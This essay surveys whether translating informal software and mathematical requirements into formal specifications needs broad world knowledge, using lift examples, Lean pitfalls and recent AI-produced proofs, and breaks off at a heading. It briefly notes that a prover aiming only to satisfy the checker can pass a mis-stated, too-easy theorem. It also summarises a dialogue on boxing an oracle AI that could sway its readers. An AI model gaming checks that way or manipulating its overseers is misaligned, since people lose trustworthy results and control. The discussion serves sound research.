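# Does translating informal requirements into formal specifications require a general world model?

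## What is being translated, and what is in dispute

A formal specification states what a computer system must do, in a language whose mathematical rules give every expression an exact meaning. A computer can therefore check a design or a program against the specification, and can sometimes prove that no run of the program will violate it. Engineers have done this for an operating system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software. But specifications usually start as informal requirements, such as a sentence in a contract, a bug report or a customer's remark about what the system should do, and somebody has to translate these into the formal language.

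Researchers call automatic translation from informal to formal language autoformalization. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, by Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, reviews 81 papers and defines it as a computing system turning an informal expression into a valid formal one that has the same meaning by some stated criterion. That criterion is hard to set. Formal languages usually express less than English does, so a translator has to choose which aspects of the meaning to keep. No program can test directly whether an English expression and a formal one mean the same, so researchers use a measure that can be computed, such as similarity to an expert's translation.

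The dispute is about what a translator has to know. Translation may require a general world model, meaning knowledge of language, physical things and people broad enough to answer questions in fields nobody prepared the system for. Or a narrow system, with knowledge of one field or one formal language, may be enough as long as people check its output.

### Requirement, specification and environment assumption

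The most useful vocabulary for this comes from the software engineer Michael Jackson, who developed it with Pamela Zave. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had sorted out some basic questions about what requirements are. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) starts by separating the machine, which the engineers will build, from the environment, the part of the world the machine will affect. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers.

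A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the environment once the machine is running. For example, when someone presses the button, the lift should come to that floor. The customer can state this without mentioning a computer. A specification states what the machine must do, and it may refer only to events and states that the machine can sense or control. The lift's computer can switch the motor on and read a sensor in the shaft, but it has no direct access to the position of the car. An environment assumption connects what the machine can sense and control to what the requirement describes, by stating how the surroundings behave whatever the machine does.

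Jackson labels the assumptions E, the specification S and the requirement R, and relates them like this:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the right side from the left. In the lift example, if the motor raises the car and a sensor comes on as the car reaches a floor (E), and the machine runs the motor until the sensor comes on (S), then the car reaches the floor (R).

Jackson deliberately calls this an entailment rather than an implication. In an entailment, R has to follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so E must already contain every fact about the world that the argument uses. The implication "if E and S, then R" would usually be another claim about lifts, and someone would have to find out whether it was true.

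The relation also explains how a system can fail without a bug. If the cable slips, the machine satisfies S but the car doesn't move. Jackson distinguishes such failures from programming errors and traces them to requirements work in which someone identified the wrong requirement, expressed it unclearly, or reasoned from a false picture of the machine's surroundings.

"Translating the requirement" therefore means putting R into a formal language, collecting and formalizing E, and finding an S that completes the argument. Jackson assigns the reasoning about R and E to people who know the field, so programmers can then work from S alone.

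### Three formulas in temporal logic

Researchers often translate requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the door is open". The usual connectives combine them (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"), and four operators specify when they hold: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Three formulas about a lift illustrate all of these.

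- **G ¬(moving ∧ open)**. At every moment, it is not the case that the car is moving and the door is open.
- **G (called → F here)**. At every moment, if someone is calling the lift, then the lift is here at that moment or at some later one.
- **G (called → X (lit U here))**. At every moment, if someone is calling the lift, then from the next step the light stays on until the lift is here, and the lift does get here.

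Reading such formulas is easier than noticing what they permit. The second formula is too loose, meaning that it allows behaviour nobody intended. It sets no deadline, so a lift that arrives a year later satisfies it. The first formula is too strict for some lifts, meaning that it forbids behaviour people do intend. The doors of these lifts begin to open while the car is still creeping level with the floor. Noticing this requires knowing something about lifts, because nothing in the logic reveals it.

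Jackson says a specification must reduce to two sentence patterns, which are close to LTL formulas, though his paper does not use LTL. The first, "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", becomes G (c → F e) without the time limit. The second, "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", becomes G (c → ¬e).

### What a proof tool guarantees

Two kinds of tool work with formal statements. A model checker searches the possible runs of a system for one that violates a formula. A proof checker confirms that every step of a finished argument, written in a language such as Lean or Rocq, obeys the rules of the logic. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes encountering model checking as a student. The class gave a model checker called SPIN a description of a communication protocol and its desired properties, expressed in LTL, and SPIN returned a run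 in which the protocol violated the specification. This indicated a bug "in one or the other", as Donaldson puts it, but SPIN could not determine which.

The guarantee relates two formal objects. It assumes that the specification expresses what people wanted, that the assumptions are true of the world, that the formal description of the system matches the system that runs, and that the tool works.

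People have made a lot of progress on proof checkers themselves. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, including in Lean's kernel, the small component that every Lean proof must pass. Lean's developers encouraged outsiders to build independent checkers, and one public collection now holds 36. Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a proof of correctness.

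That checker was soon used on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof, a 17-million-line Lean library, on 20 November 2026. A day later the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Machines compiled the library, ran several independent checkers over the exported proof, and compared the theorem it proves with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People had to judge whether Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians mean, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

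That statement was sound before the proof arrived, but others are harder to trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem and compile without errors. They are trivially false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader spots this at once, but would need much longer to check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which in one AI-generated library depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter, and thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that a proof of it exists. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and by the post's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI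 never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

All of this is pure mathematics, so there is no physical environment, such as a lift shaft, to describe incorrectly. Translating a requirement on a physical system involves the same difficulty and also requires describing E correctly.

### Who states the theorem

An old argument in AI safety depends on this point. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents it as a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safe. Bob keeps finding ways for such an AI to influence the people who read the answers, and each time Alice further restricts what it can output. In the end the AI outputs only proofs, from the standard axioms of set theory, of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier checks the proof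 and outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite destroys it.

Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. In Bob's own field, mathematical research on AI safety, people hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. Most of the work is thinking up the theorems, and a perfect prover would have put the field ahead by a week or a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too. Bob answers that this would again give the AI many ways to influence what people build.

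Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions it relies on, so it matters who or what can do the translating. If a narrow tool and some careful people can turn informal requirements into theorem statements, then society can use a very powerful prover while trusting only the checker, the tool and the people. If translation takes a general world model, society must also trust a broadly knowledgeable AI at the one step where the checker offers no protection.

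Alice's example of a question for the oracle was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI has now proved. This rather supports Bob, because the statement of the hypothesis was already in a library, and most of what people want from software is not in any library.

Formal proofs now take much less human labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kleppmann's *Prediction* had considered what such a change would mean for software in December 2025. It gives the example of the seL4 operating system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to prove correct. Kleppmann argued that once AI takes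 over that labour, the challenge moves to defining the specification, because someone still has to know whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. This left Kleppmann fairly unworried, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and although an AI that translates between English and logic might lose some subtleties, this "seems like a manageable risk".

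Others who work with specifications see more difficulty. Donaldson quotes an older claim by Hall that "the mathematics for specification is easy" and replies that, in his experience, writing specifications is harder than that. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* separates things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. It puts a verified version of GCC, a large and widely used compiler, in the second group, because enough money and mathematicians could produce one within a year. But it describes the systems that lend themselves to specification as a tiny niche. Donaldson's current project, on software that runs language models, has a clean mathematical specification to aim at, which he calls unusual for a large system.

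Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured this translation directly in *SWE-Proof*. They took 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects and wrote a correct formal specification for each. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model at the time, to resolve the issues. Unaided, the model resolved 85.0%. When it first wrote its own specification and verified its code against that, it did no better, resolving 83.8% to 85.6% depending on the verification language. When it was given the correct specification, it resolved about 95%. Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from the report and the code passed an audit. The most common fault was that a specification was right about the functions it covered but too loose, because it left out others that the report required.

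This supports Kleppmann's view of where the difficulty moves, but casts some doubt on "manageable". It is weaker evidence about world models. Claude Opus 4.8 has very broad knowledge and still left things out, so broad knowledge is evidently not enough. The reference specifications also came from an AI agent, but that agent could see the correct fix and the hidden tests, and went through repeated rounds of criticism. Ma and colleagues did not separate the effect of the extra documents from that of the criticism. Still, their results fit the idea that the tested model mostly lacked information about what the developers wanted, which is different from knowledge of the world. The auditors were also language models, and the researchers treat their verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

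### Two meanings of "world model"

The phrase "world model" causes confusion because people use it for two different things. Here it means broad knowledge inside a trained system, such as the knowledge that lets a language model answer questions about lifts, tax law and pregnancy without special preparation. Nobody can check this knowledge line by line.

Elsewhere, "world model" means an explicit mathematical description of the surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the phrase this way when it proposes proving AI systems safe relative to such a description. So does one of the planning papers that Mensfelt and colleagues reviewed, in which the "world model" is the formal text the translation produces. In Jackson's terms, an explicit model belongs to E. Every formal argument about a physical system needs one, even if it is only a line or two about a motor and a sensor. That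 does not settle whether its author needs a general world model in the first sense.

### The two positions

Jackson's paper contains the best short argument for each side.

The case for broad knowledge begins with his remark that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, since any number of considerations could turn out to be relevant. Words like "sale" and "payment" also mean different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker on different days. A tool with a dictionary and a grammar will translate the sentence it receives without detecting that something has been left out. A translator has to know how certain lifts behave to see that a ban on moving with open doors is wrong for them, and the next requirement may be about theatre bookings or aircraft. On this view, the ability to notice what is missing is general knowledge, and no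 one can build it into a tool in advance.

Defenders of the narrow approach can agree that somebody has to know these things but deny that the translator must. Jackson himself recommends describing the environment with as few basic terms as possible, each with a reliable rule for recognising what it refers to. He calls the result a "narrow bridge" between the world and its description. Once people who know the field have chosen these terms and written E, the entailment has to hold without further appeal to the world, so only work with symbols remains. People have to stay involved anyway, because R expresses what they want, and knowing physics doesn't give a machine the authority to decide that. A translator with fixed rules also makes the same choice every time, so its users can learn where it goes wrong.

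The two sides disagree about whether people can write down the relevant knowledge before they know which knowledge is relevant, even though they could agree on how much the whole job takes. An exception that somebody has thought of takes one more line in E. Exceptions that an expert would have mentioned if anyone had asked are harder to capture, because knowing what to ask may itself take broad knowledge.

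This question is best examined one translation step at a time, by asking what someone must know to get each step right and whether that knowledge can come from the translator, from documents or from a person. For G (called → F here), the translator must know what the operators mean, but a small program can encode all of that. The signal names are in the wiring documents. The building's owner decides how long a passenger may reasonably wait, so no translator can look that up, however broad its knowledge. The early-opening doors might be described in the manufacturer's manual, or only a technician might remember them. A fact that no project document contains and that nobody thinks to mention counts in favour of a general world model, provided that a broadly trained system supplies it more reliably than the technician would when shown the formula.

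## Sorting requirements by how much of the world they mention

How much a translator has to know depends heavily on the requirement. Some mention nothing outside mathematics, and others are about what happens to a tenant with a broken boiler. A translator should therefore sort the requirements first, and five kinds are enough for most purposes.

| Kind of requirement | Example | What it refers to |
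|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statement | No positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. | Numbers |
| Property of a program alone | The program never reads or writes outside its own memory. | The program and the processor's instructions |
| Behaviour at a documented interface | The program can read any file that follows the published Zstandard format. | The program and a document that other programmers also follow |
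| Physical outcome | The lift stops level with the floor. | Motors, cables and sensors |
| Outcome for people | A tenant who reports a broken boiler gets a repair within a reasonable time. | Tenants, landlords and what they owe each other |

Requirements further down the table need more of Jackson's environment assumptions. A mathematical statement needs none. A statement about a program alone needs a description of the processor, but the same description works for every program that runs on it. For a statement about a documented interface, we also have to assume that the program on the other side follows the document. For the last two kinds, someone has to describe cables or tenants, often with no published description to copy.

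*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) similarly compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which has a simple interface and well-defined behaviour. A user interface is like the seat, and "there is no mathematical formula for it". Keles doubts that software close to the user has any uniform notion of correctness, although particular properties of it can be right or wrong. Keles wants people to say which properties of software were verified instead of calling the software "formally verified". For the same reason, the table sorts requirements rather than systems. A single lift controller has requirements about its own memory, about the signals it exchanges with the motor drive, and about where the lift stops.

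### A compression program

The first thing people want from a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This is easy to write as a formula:

∀x  decompress(compress(x)) = x

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and x ranges over finite sequences of bits. To write the formula, a translator has to know which function of the program compresses and which decompresses, but not what the files contain. A small tool with a template for "doing A and then B gives back the original" could produce the formula.

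But a program can satisfy the formula without saving any space, if both functions return their input unchanged. Requiring compress(x) to always be shorter than x would rule that program out, but no program can satisfy both conditions. There are 2ⁿ files of exactly n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 files with fewer bits, so at least two of the n-bit files would share a compressed form, and decompress could return only one of them.

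Customers want the files they have to get smaller, and whether that happens depends on what they keep on their disks. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, compared Zstandard, a recent compression format, with three older ones by running them all on 64 MiB of Lean source code, which is a measurement rather than a proof. So in the sentence "the program should make files smaller without losing anything", losing nothing is a requirement about the program alone, while making files smaller is one about the world.

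Reading files that other people's programs have written is a requirement of the third kind. Langley built a Zstandard decompressor in Lean from the format's public standard. Part of the format uses a table of numbered states. Each state gives the decompressor a symbol to output, a number of bits to read next, and a baseline number to add to those bits to find the next state. The compressed file includes only approximate probabilities for the symbols, and the standard prescribes how to build the table from them.

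If a compressor and a decompressor both build the table in some other order, they can still satisfy the round-trip formula on every file, but the decompressor will garble other people's files. Studying the formula would not reveal this problem, because the required order is given in the standard. Langley found the standard terse but sufficient for writing a decompressor, and had to read one part of it half a dozen times. A translator working on this kind of requirement needs patience with technical documents and some background in the subject, but almost no other knowledge.

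### The 123 libraries

The absence of memory errors is the best-known example of a property that depends only on the program, and AI has now proved it on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

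The properties came from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of partly random inputs and reports any that make it crash. It can also contain assertions, which are conditions that stop the program if they turn out to be false. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs tests like these on open-source software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the outcomes that existing tests expect as properties of compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 test programs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. For a test program P, the property is roughly this:

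∀x (size(x) < 64 MB → P exits normally on input x)

Here "exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions.

This is a strong case for narrow translation, since almost no English had to be translated. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which functions to exercise and what to assert, and had expressed those choices in code. Anthropic and Theorem chose the general form of the property, which is the same for every library. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the conversion from test to specification as automatic.

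How much such a proof guarantees depends on the test. If a fuzz test for a compression library compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that nothing has changed, the proof covers the round-trip formula for inputs up to the size limit. If the test has no assertions, the proof can show that the library doesn't crash but not that it works, because a library that ignores its input and returns immediately would also pass.

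Anthropic also states limits on the proofs. They treat each program as a single-threaded binary with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. OpenNET notes that they don't cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware. They also don't cover functions that no fuzz test reaches. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Some of the proofs are about code that Claude had patched first.

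The processor model is an environment assumption, and it can be wrong. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to prove that xv6, a small operating system kernel, does not crash. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the Sail RISC-V model, the formal description of the processor that the proof relies on. Someone could have stated "the kernel does not crash" correctly and still have reasoned from a false description of the processor. Fixing such an error doesn't take broad knowledge, though, since many projects share the model and a correction helps all of them.

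The xv6 researchers also report that they did not prove that every process keeps making progress, or that one process cannot read another's data. Both are properties of the program alone, so translating them requires few facts about its surroundings. But someone has to think of asking for them, and this requires some idea of what people use an operating system for.

In another project, people kept that job. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about a library that decompresses files. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions and passed on revisions that people had approved, while people kept authority over the specifications and the models. The theorems also depend on assumptions, but these are about how other code calls each function.

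Anthropic's project also included work at documented interfaces. Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the format's public standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal account of the behavior of CPython, the standard Python implementation. Nobody can prove that this account matches CPython as people actually run it, so the account needs testing. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. That leaves about 850 programs on which they disagreed. This is a very good result, but it is test evidence, not a proof, and it was available only because CPython already existed and could run the programs.

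### How Anthropic checked the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem

A statement in pure mathematics doesn't have to describe a processor, and it can be far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state in Lean, while Anthropic's formal proof has 13 million lines. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic checked the statement with a comparator, a program that compares the theorem at the end of a proof with a reference statement. The theorem matched the reference, which was Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents had not added any assumptions of their own. The comparator only had to match two formal texts, which requires no understanding of numbers or the world. People had already translated the theorem into Lean when they wrote Mathlib's version. Anyone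 who knows a little Lean can see that this version excludes zero, unlike the trivially false version in Xena's post.

The agents had to formalize much more than this, working from a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Only the final statement, with the definitions it uses, has to mean what people take it to mean. Errors in the 29,500 intermediate statements would not undermine the result. If an agent misstates a lemma so that it is false, Lean should accept no proof of it. If the misstated lemma is true, it either helps with the next step or is useless.

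The protection disappears when others reuse the intermediate results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who started a community effort to formalize the theorem in 2024, said the project shows that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on. Someone who builds on them by taking a definition from the middle of the library because of its name has to check that the definition matches the name.

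The Riemann hypothesis shows even more clearly that stating a theorem and proving it take different knowledge. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks. Sutherland told NPR that nobody understands the proof, himself included, yet he is more confident in it than in any other proof. His confidence is reasonable because experts had already vetted the statement. Novaknown calls this vetting the proof's strongest point, since the most common way to get a misleading proof past a checker is to prove a slightly different statement.

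### How mathematicians and machines misstate mathematics

Most theorems have no reviewed formal statement in a library. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release a few days after it appeared. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and claimed full or partial progress on 372. The release included a complete Lean proof for 42% of these results. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

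In Xena's later count, roughly one Lean file in eight did not state its paper's main theorem. A file can prove a lemma or a special case on purpose, so this fraction is not an error rate for translation.

Mistakes are easy to make because Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers, division rounds down, so 4 / 5 is 0, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is also 0. Division by zero gives 0 instead of an error. These conventions are convenient for writing proofs, but each can change what a statement means without the writer noticing.

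A conjecture of Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus illustrates the danger. It holds that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three fractions 1/a, 1/b and 1/c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A natural first attempt in Lean looks like this:

`∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 2 → ∃ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧ 4 / n = 1 / a + 1 / b + 1 / c`

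Here ∃ means "there exist" and ℕ is the set of natural numbers. Symbol by symbol, this matches the English. But every variable is a natural number, so Lean rounds every division down. For any n above 4, the left side is 0. Choosing 2 for a, b and c makes the right side 0 + 0 + 0, and the equation holds. Only three cases remain:

- For n = 2, the left side is 2, and a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 gives 1 + 1 + 0.
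- For n = 3 and n = 4, the left side is 1, and a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 gives 1 + 0 + 0.

This proof of the formal statement is complete but irrelevant to the conjecture. Writing the left side as `(4 / n : ℚ)` fixes the statement by making Lean divide in the rational numbers, ℚ.

Other mistakes in the same statement are harmless. Suppose the translator uses ℚ correctly but forgets to require that a, b and c are positive. Lean then allows c = 0 and defines 1/0 as 0, so a sum of two fractions would qualify. But the identity 1/b = 1/(b+1) + 1/(b(b+1)) splits one fraction into two, so any shorter sum can be turned into a sum of three. The faulty statement is therefore true exactly when the correct one is. It takes some mathematics to tell which mistakes are harmless and which are fatal.

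Mistakes that make a statement false tend to be noticed, because no proof can succeed. Langley describes how galling it is to work on a goal for hours and then realize that it is false. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. A powerful prover makes this worse. A person who finds a four-line proof of a famous conjecture will probably suspect the statement, but nothing prompts a system that only has to satisfy the checker to do the same. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for software were also most often too loose.

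These errors come from not knowing a formal language or the habits of mathematicians, such as leaving out exceptions that every colleague would take for granted. They cannot come from ignorance of lifts or tenants. If a system mistranslates a third of a set of requirements about aircraft, some of those failures may be of the Erdős–Straus sort, which no knowledge of aircraft would prevent. A fair test of whether translation requires a world model has to separate those failures from ones caused by ignorance of aircraft.

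Some claims in mathematics depend on facts about people, but they are not part of the theorem. Novaknown reports that of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems tracked by the mathematician Terence Tao, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. The theorems could be stated and proved correctly, and the mistake was thinking the problems were unsolved. Whether a problem is open depends on what people have published, which Lean cannot check.

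### When the sources disagree

Sorting requirements assumes that they are definite, which Galois doubts for most real systems. The systems that formalize naturally, such as compilers, parsers and microkernels, have a clear boundary and a fairly simple mathematical description. Their designers and users agree on that description, and it changes little as the system evolves. Other systems have too many specifications. Manuals, slide decks, tests, regulations, customers' preferences and the team's unwritten know-how each cover part of the system, and they do not match.

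When Galois asks for the specification of a giant system, the client may send two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. If Galois reports that the system does something the document rules out, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. When Galois asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, the client often hasn't thought about it.

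A translator with broad knowledge could read the 7,000 pages and list the contradictions, and it might guess which ones matter. But when the client hasn't decided what it wants, there is no fact for the translator to know. Galois expects that once AI makes proofs easy to produce, every compiler and microkernel will quickly be verified, and people will then be stuck because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

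The requirement "The program opens PDF files" is hard to sort. It describes behaviour at a documented interface, since the PDF Association maintains a standard for the format, but it also depends on what users will tolerate. Many real files break the standard, and users who can't open a file tend to blame the program that reads it rather than the one that wrote it. So every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. A specification that simply formalized the standard would be too strict, because it would forbid opening files that users expect to open.

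Galois worked on this with the PDF Association for several years, in a research programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They used a language designed for describing file formats. The resulting formal specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what Galois thought they should do. Given the participants' expertise, lack of knowledge can hardly explain the mismatch.

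The objection is much weaker against modest properties. Someone can prove that a PDF reader never crashes on any input under 64 MB without defining what a PDF is, because the property covers every sequence of bytes under that size, valid or not. Galois accepts such specifications and gives Rust as an example, since its compiler rules out memory errors in safe code. It also recommends looking for specifications that, like test cases, are immediately useful and take developers little effort. The 123-library project fits that advice well, since its specifications were test cases to begin with.

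Someone with the authority to choose between conflicting sources has to do so before the sorting can be final, but requirements that avoid the disputed terms can go ahead in the meantime. For example, "never crashes" can go ahead because it doesn't use the term "PDF", while "opens every valid PDF" has to wait until someone settles which files are valid PDFs. Galois could not classify most of the documents in one large collection as good or bad.

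## Fixing what each term refers to

Ordinary words can be as hard to define precisely as "valid PDF". In conversation, people sort out odd cases as they come up. A proof tool treats every atomic proposition as either true or false, so a translator has to decide the odd cases beforehand.

### Ground terms, designations and definitions

Jackson's method begins with a small set of ground terms, which are the terms that connect a description to the things it describes. He illustrates this with biological kinship. English has many words for relatives, but "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define the rest. For example, x is an uncle of y if this formula is true:

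male(x) ∧ ∃p ∃g (parent(p, y) ∧ parent(g, p) ∧ parent(g, x) ∧ x ≠ p)

In words, x is male and shares a parent with one of y's parents. Under this formula, a mother's half-brother is an uncle and an aunt's husband is not, while the English word leaves both cases vague.

Some terms have to be left without a formal definition, or the definitions would be circular. Jackson explains each of these ground terms with a designation, an informal rule for recognising the thing it refers to. For the term "mother", the rule "x is the mother of y" leaves readers unsure whether to include stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "natural mother" leaves surrogate mothers unclear. Jackson settles on "genetic mother", while noting that even this could fail if genetic engineering one day lets a child inherit from several mothers. He accepts that no rule is perfect, but each one has to be good enough for as long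 as people use the system. The rule "b is a bird" might be good enough for a system in a children's zoo, but not for one that supports the study of evolution.

Some convenient nouns make bad ground terms. Airline staff talk about flights all day, so "flight" looks like an obvious choice for an airline's software. But Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether one flight can have two legs on different planes, whether two flights can combine into one, and whether two planes can fly a busy shuttle flight at the same time. These questions are hard to answer, so he leaves flights out. He designates planes, take-offs and landings instead, because people can reliably tell one plane or one landing from another. From these he defines a trip, which consists of a plane p, a take-off e at time t₁ and a landing f at time t₂ that satisfy this formula:

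TakeOff(e, p, t₁) ∧ Land(f, p, t₂) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬∃g ∃t₃ (Land(g, p, t₃) ∧ t₁ < t₃ < t₂)

The last part rules out any other landing by the same plane in between. Most of the awkward questions now have answers. A cancelled flight produces no trip, because nothing takes off. A flight with a stopover produces two trips, and so does a shuttle flight that uses two planes.

When an airline cancels a flight, passengers ask for refunds, but no combination of take-offs and landings can express what they bought. Someone who knows about refunds would have to add ground terms for tickets or timetable entries.

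A definition only abbreviates what people could already express, while a new designation lets them express more. In Jackson's warehouse example, the expected stock of widgets is the sum of all recorded movements in and out, so a definition is enough. The actual stock is the number of widgets in the building, which needs its own designation. Saying that the two are equal is then a claim about the warehouse, and it is false if someone steals a widget. A translator who uses "stock" for both has assumed, without writing it down, that nobody steals widgets.

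### Who needs to know about the world

The ground terms make up Jackson's narrow bridge, the only connection between the formulas and the world. Conclusions drawn from the formulas can't be more accurate than the rules for recognising those terms, so a few reliable terms introduce less error than many vague ones.

Explicit designations also let readers catch false statements. Jackson argues that without them, a reader who sees a statement that looks wrong will reinterpret its words until it seems true. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case where a missing designation mattered. The control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator was connected to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve itself. A written rule for when "the valve is shut" is true would have made this mistake harder to make.

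Fixing what each term refers to clearly takes broad knowledge. To ask whether two planes can fly one shuttle flight, a person has to know that airlines do this. To reject the term "natural mother", they have to think of surrogacy, and to trust "genetic mother", they have to guess what medicine will be able to do during the system's lifetime.

The choice of terms also depends on sentences that nobody has written yet. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, discuss the sentence "Every student passed some exam". First-order logic, the usual logic of objects and their properties, allows at least three translations:

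- **∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))** treats exams as objects.
- **∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))** has no exams in it, only a property of students.
- **∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))** also includes grades.

All three can be correct. But if a later requirement mentions which exam a student passed, the version with PassedSomeExam can't express it, and if one mentions grades, only the version with Grade can express it. A translator who sees one sentence at a time has no way to choose well among them.

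Once the terms are fixed, much less knowledge is needed. An airport clerk can record landings without knowing how airlines work. But someone still has to notice when a rule no longer fits the world, as might happen with "genetic mother", and match the ordinary words of each new requirement to the existing terms.

Researchers have mostly measured the matching. Brunello and colleagues found no work in their field that directly evaluates how well a system chooses its vocabulary; researchers infer that the vocabulary was adequate when the formula is correct. So there is little evidence about choosing the vocabulary, which is where broad knowledge seems most useful.

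### A dictionary for satellite software

Dines Bjørner, a computer scientist, demanded that engineers write a rigorous description of the domain before they prescribe any requirements. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite this principle in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* to explain that translators fail on industrial documents because, without a description of the domain, each requirement stands alone and is easy to misread. They built AeroReq2LTL for software that controls the orientation of satellites in low Earth orbit.

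The test project was the software that searches for the Sun when a satellite has lost its orientation, so that the solar panels can work again. Its requirements document has 38 pages and 79 requirements. Experts in aerospace and formal methods translated these by hand, first working independently and then comparing and discussing their versions. They produced LTL formulas for 76 and excluded three, which were general summaries with no temporal content.

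To build the dictionary, a program extracted 427 requirement statements and 635 technical terms from the documents of eight earlier projects in the same family. The terms came from interface tables, which list the name, type and permitted values of each signal. A small language model sorted the terms into variables, states and operating modes. Aerospace engineers then corrected the links between phrases and variables, paying particular attention to variables with similar names, such as flagSP and flagSPS. For each new project, AeroReq2LTL adds that project's interface tables to the dictionary, and these take priority wherever projects use a term differently.

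The translation has three stages. A program extracts the requirements and the interface tables from the PDF. A general-purpose language model then rewrites each requirement using terms from the dictionary and fits it into a structured English template with slots for the operating mode, condition, component, timing and action. Finally, fixed rules convert the completed template into LTL without a language model.

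This follows Bjørner only partly. The dictionary records what phrases refer to, but it doesn't describe how satellites move or how their sensors fail. That is probably why it was practical. Eight projects from one family already shared most of their vocabulary, so the engineers could correct existing links instead of writing a theory of spacecraft.

### Requirement 39

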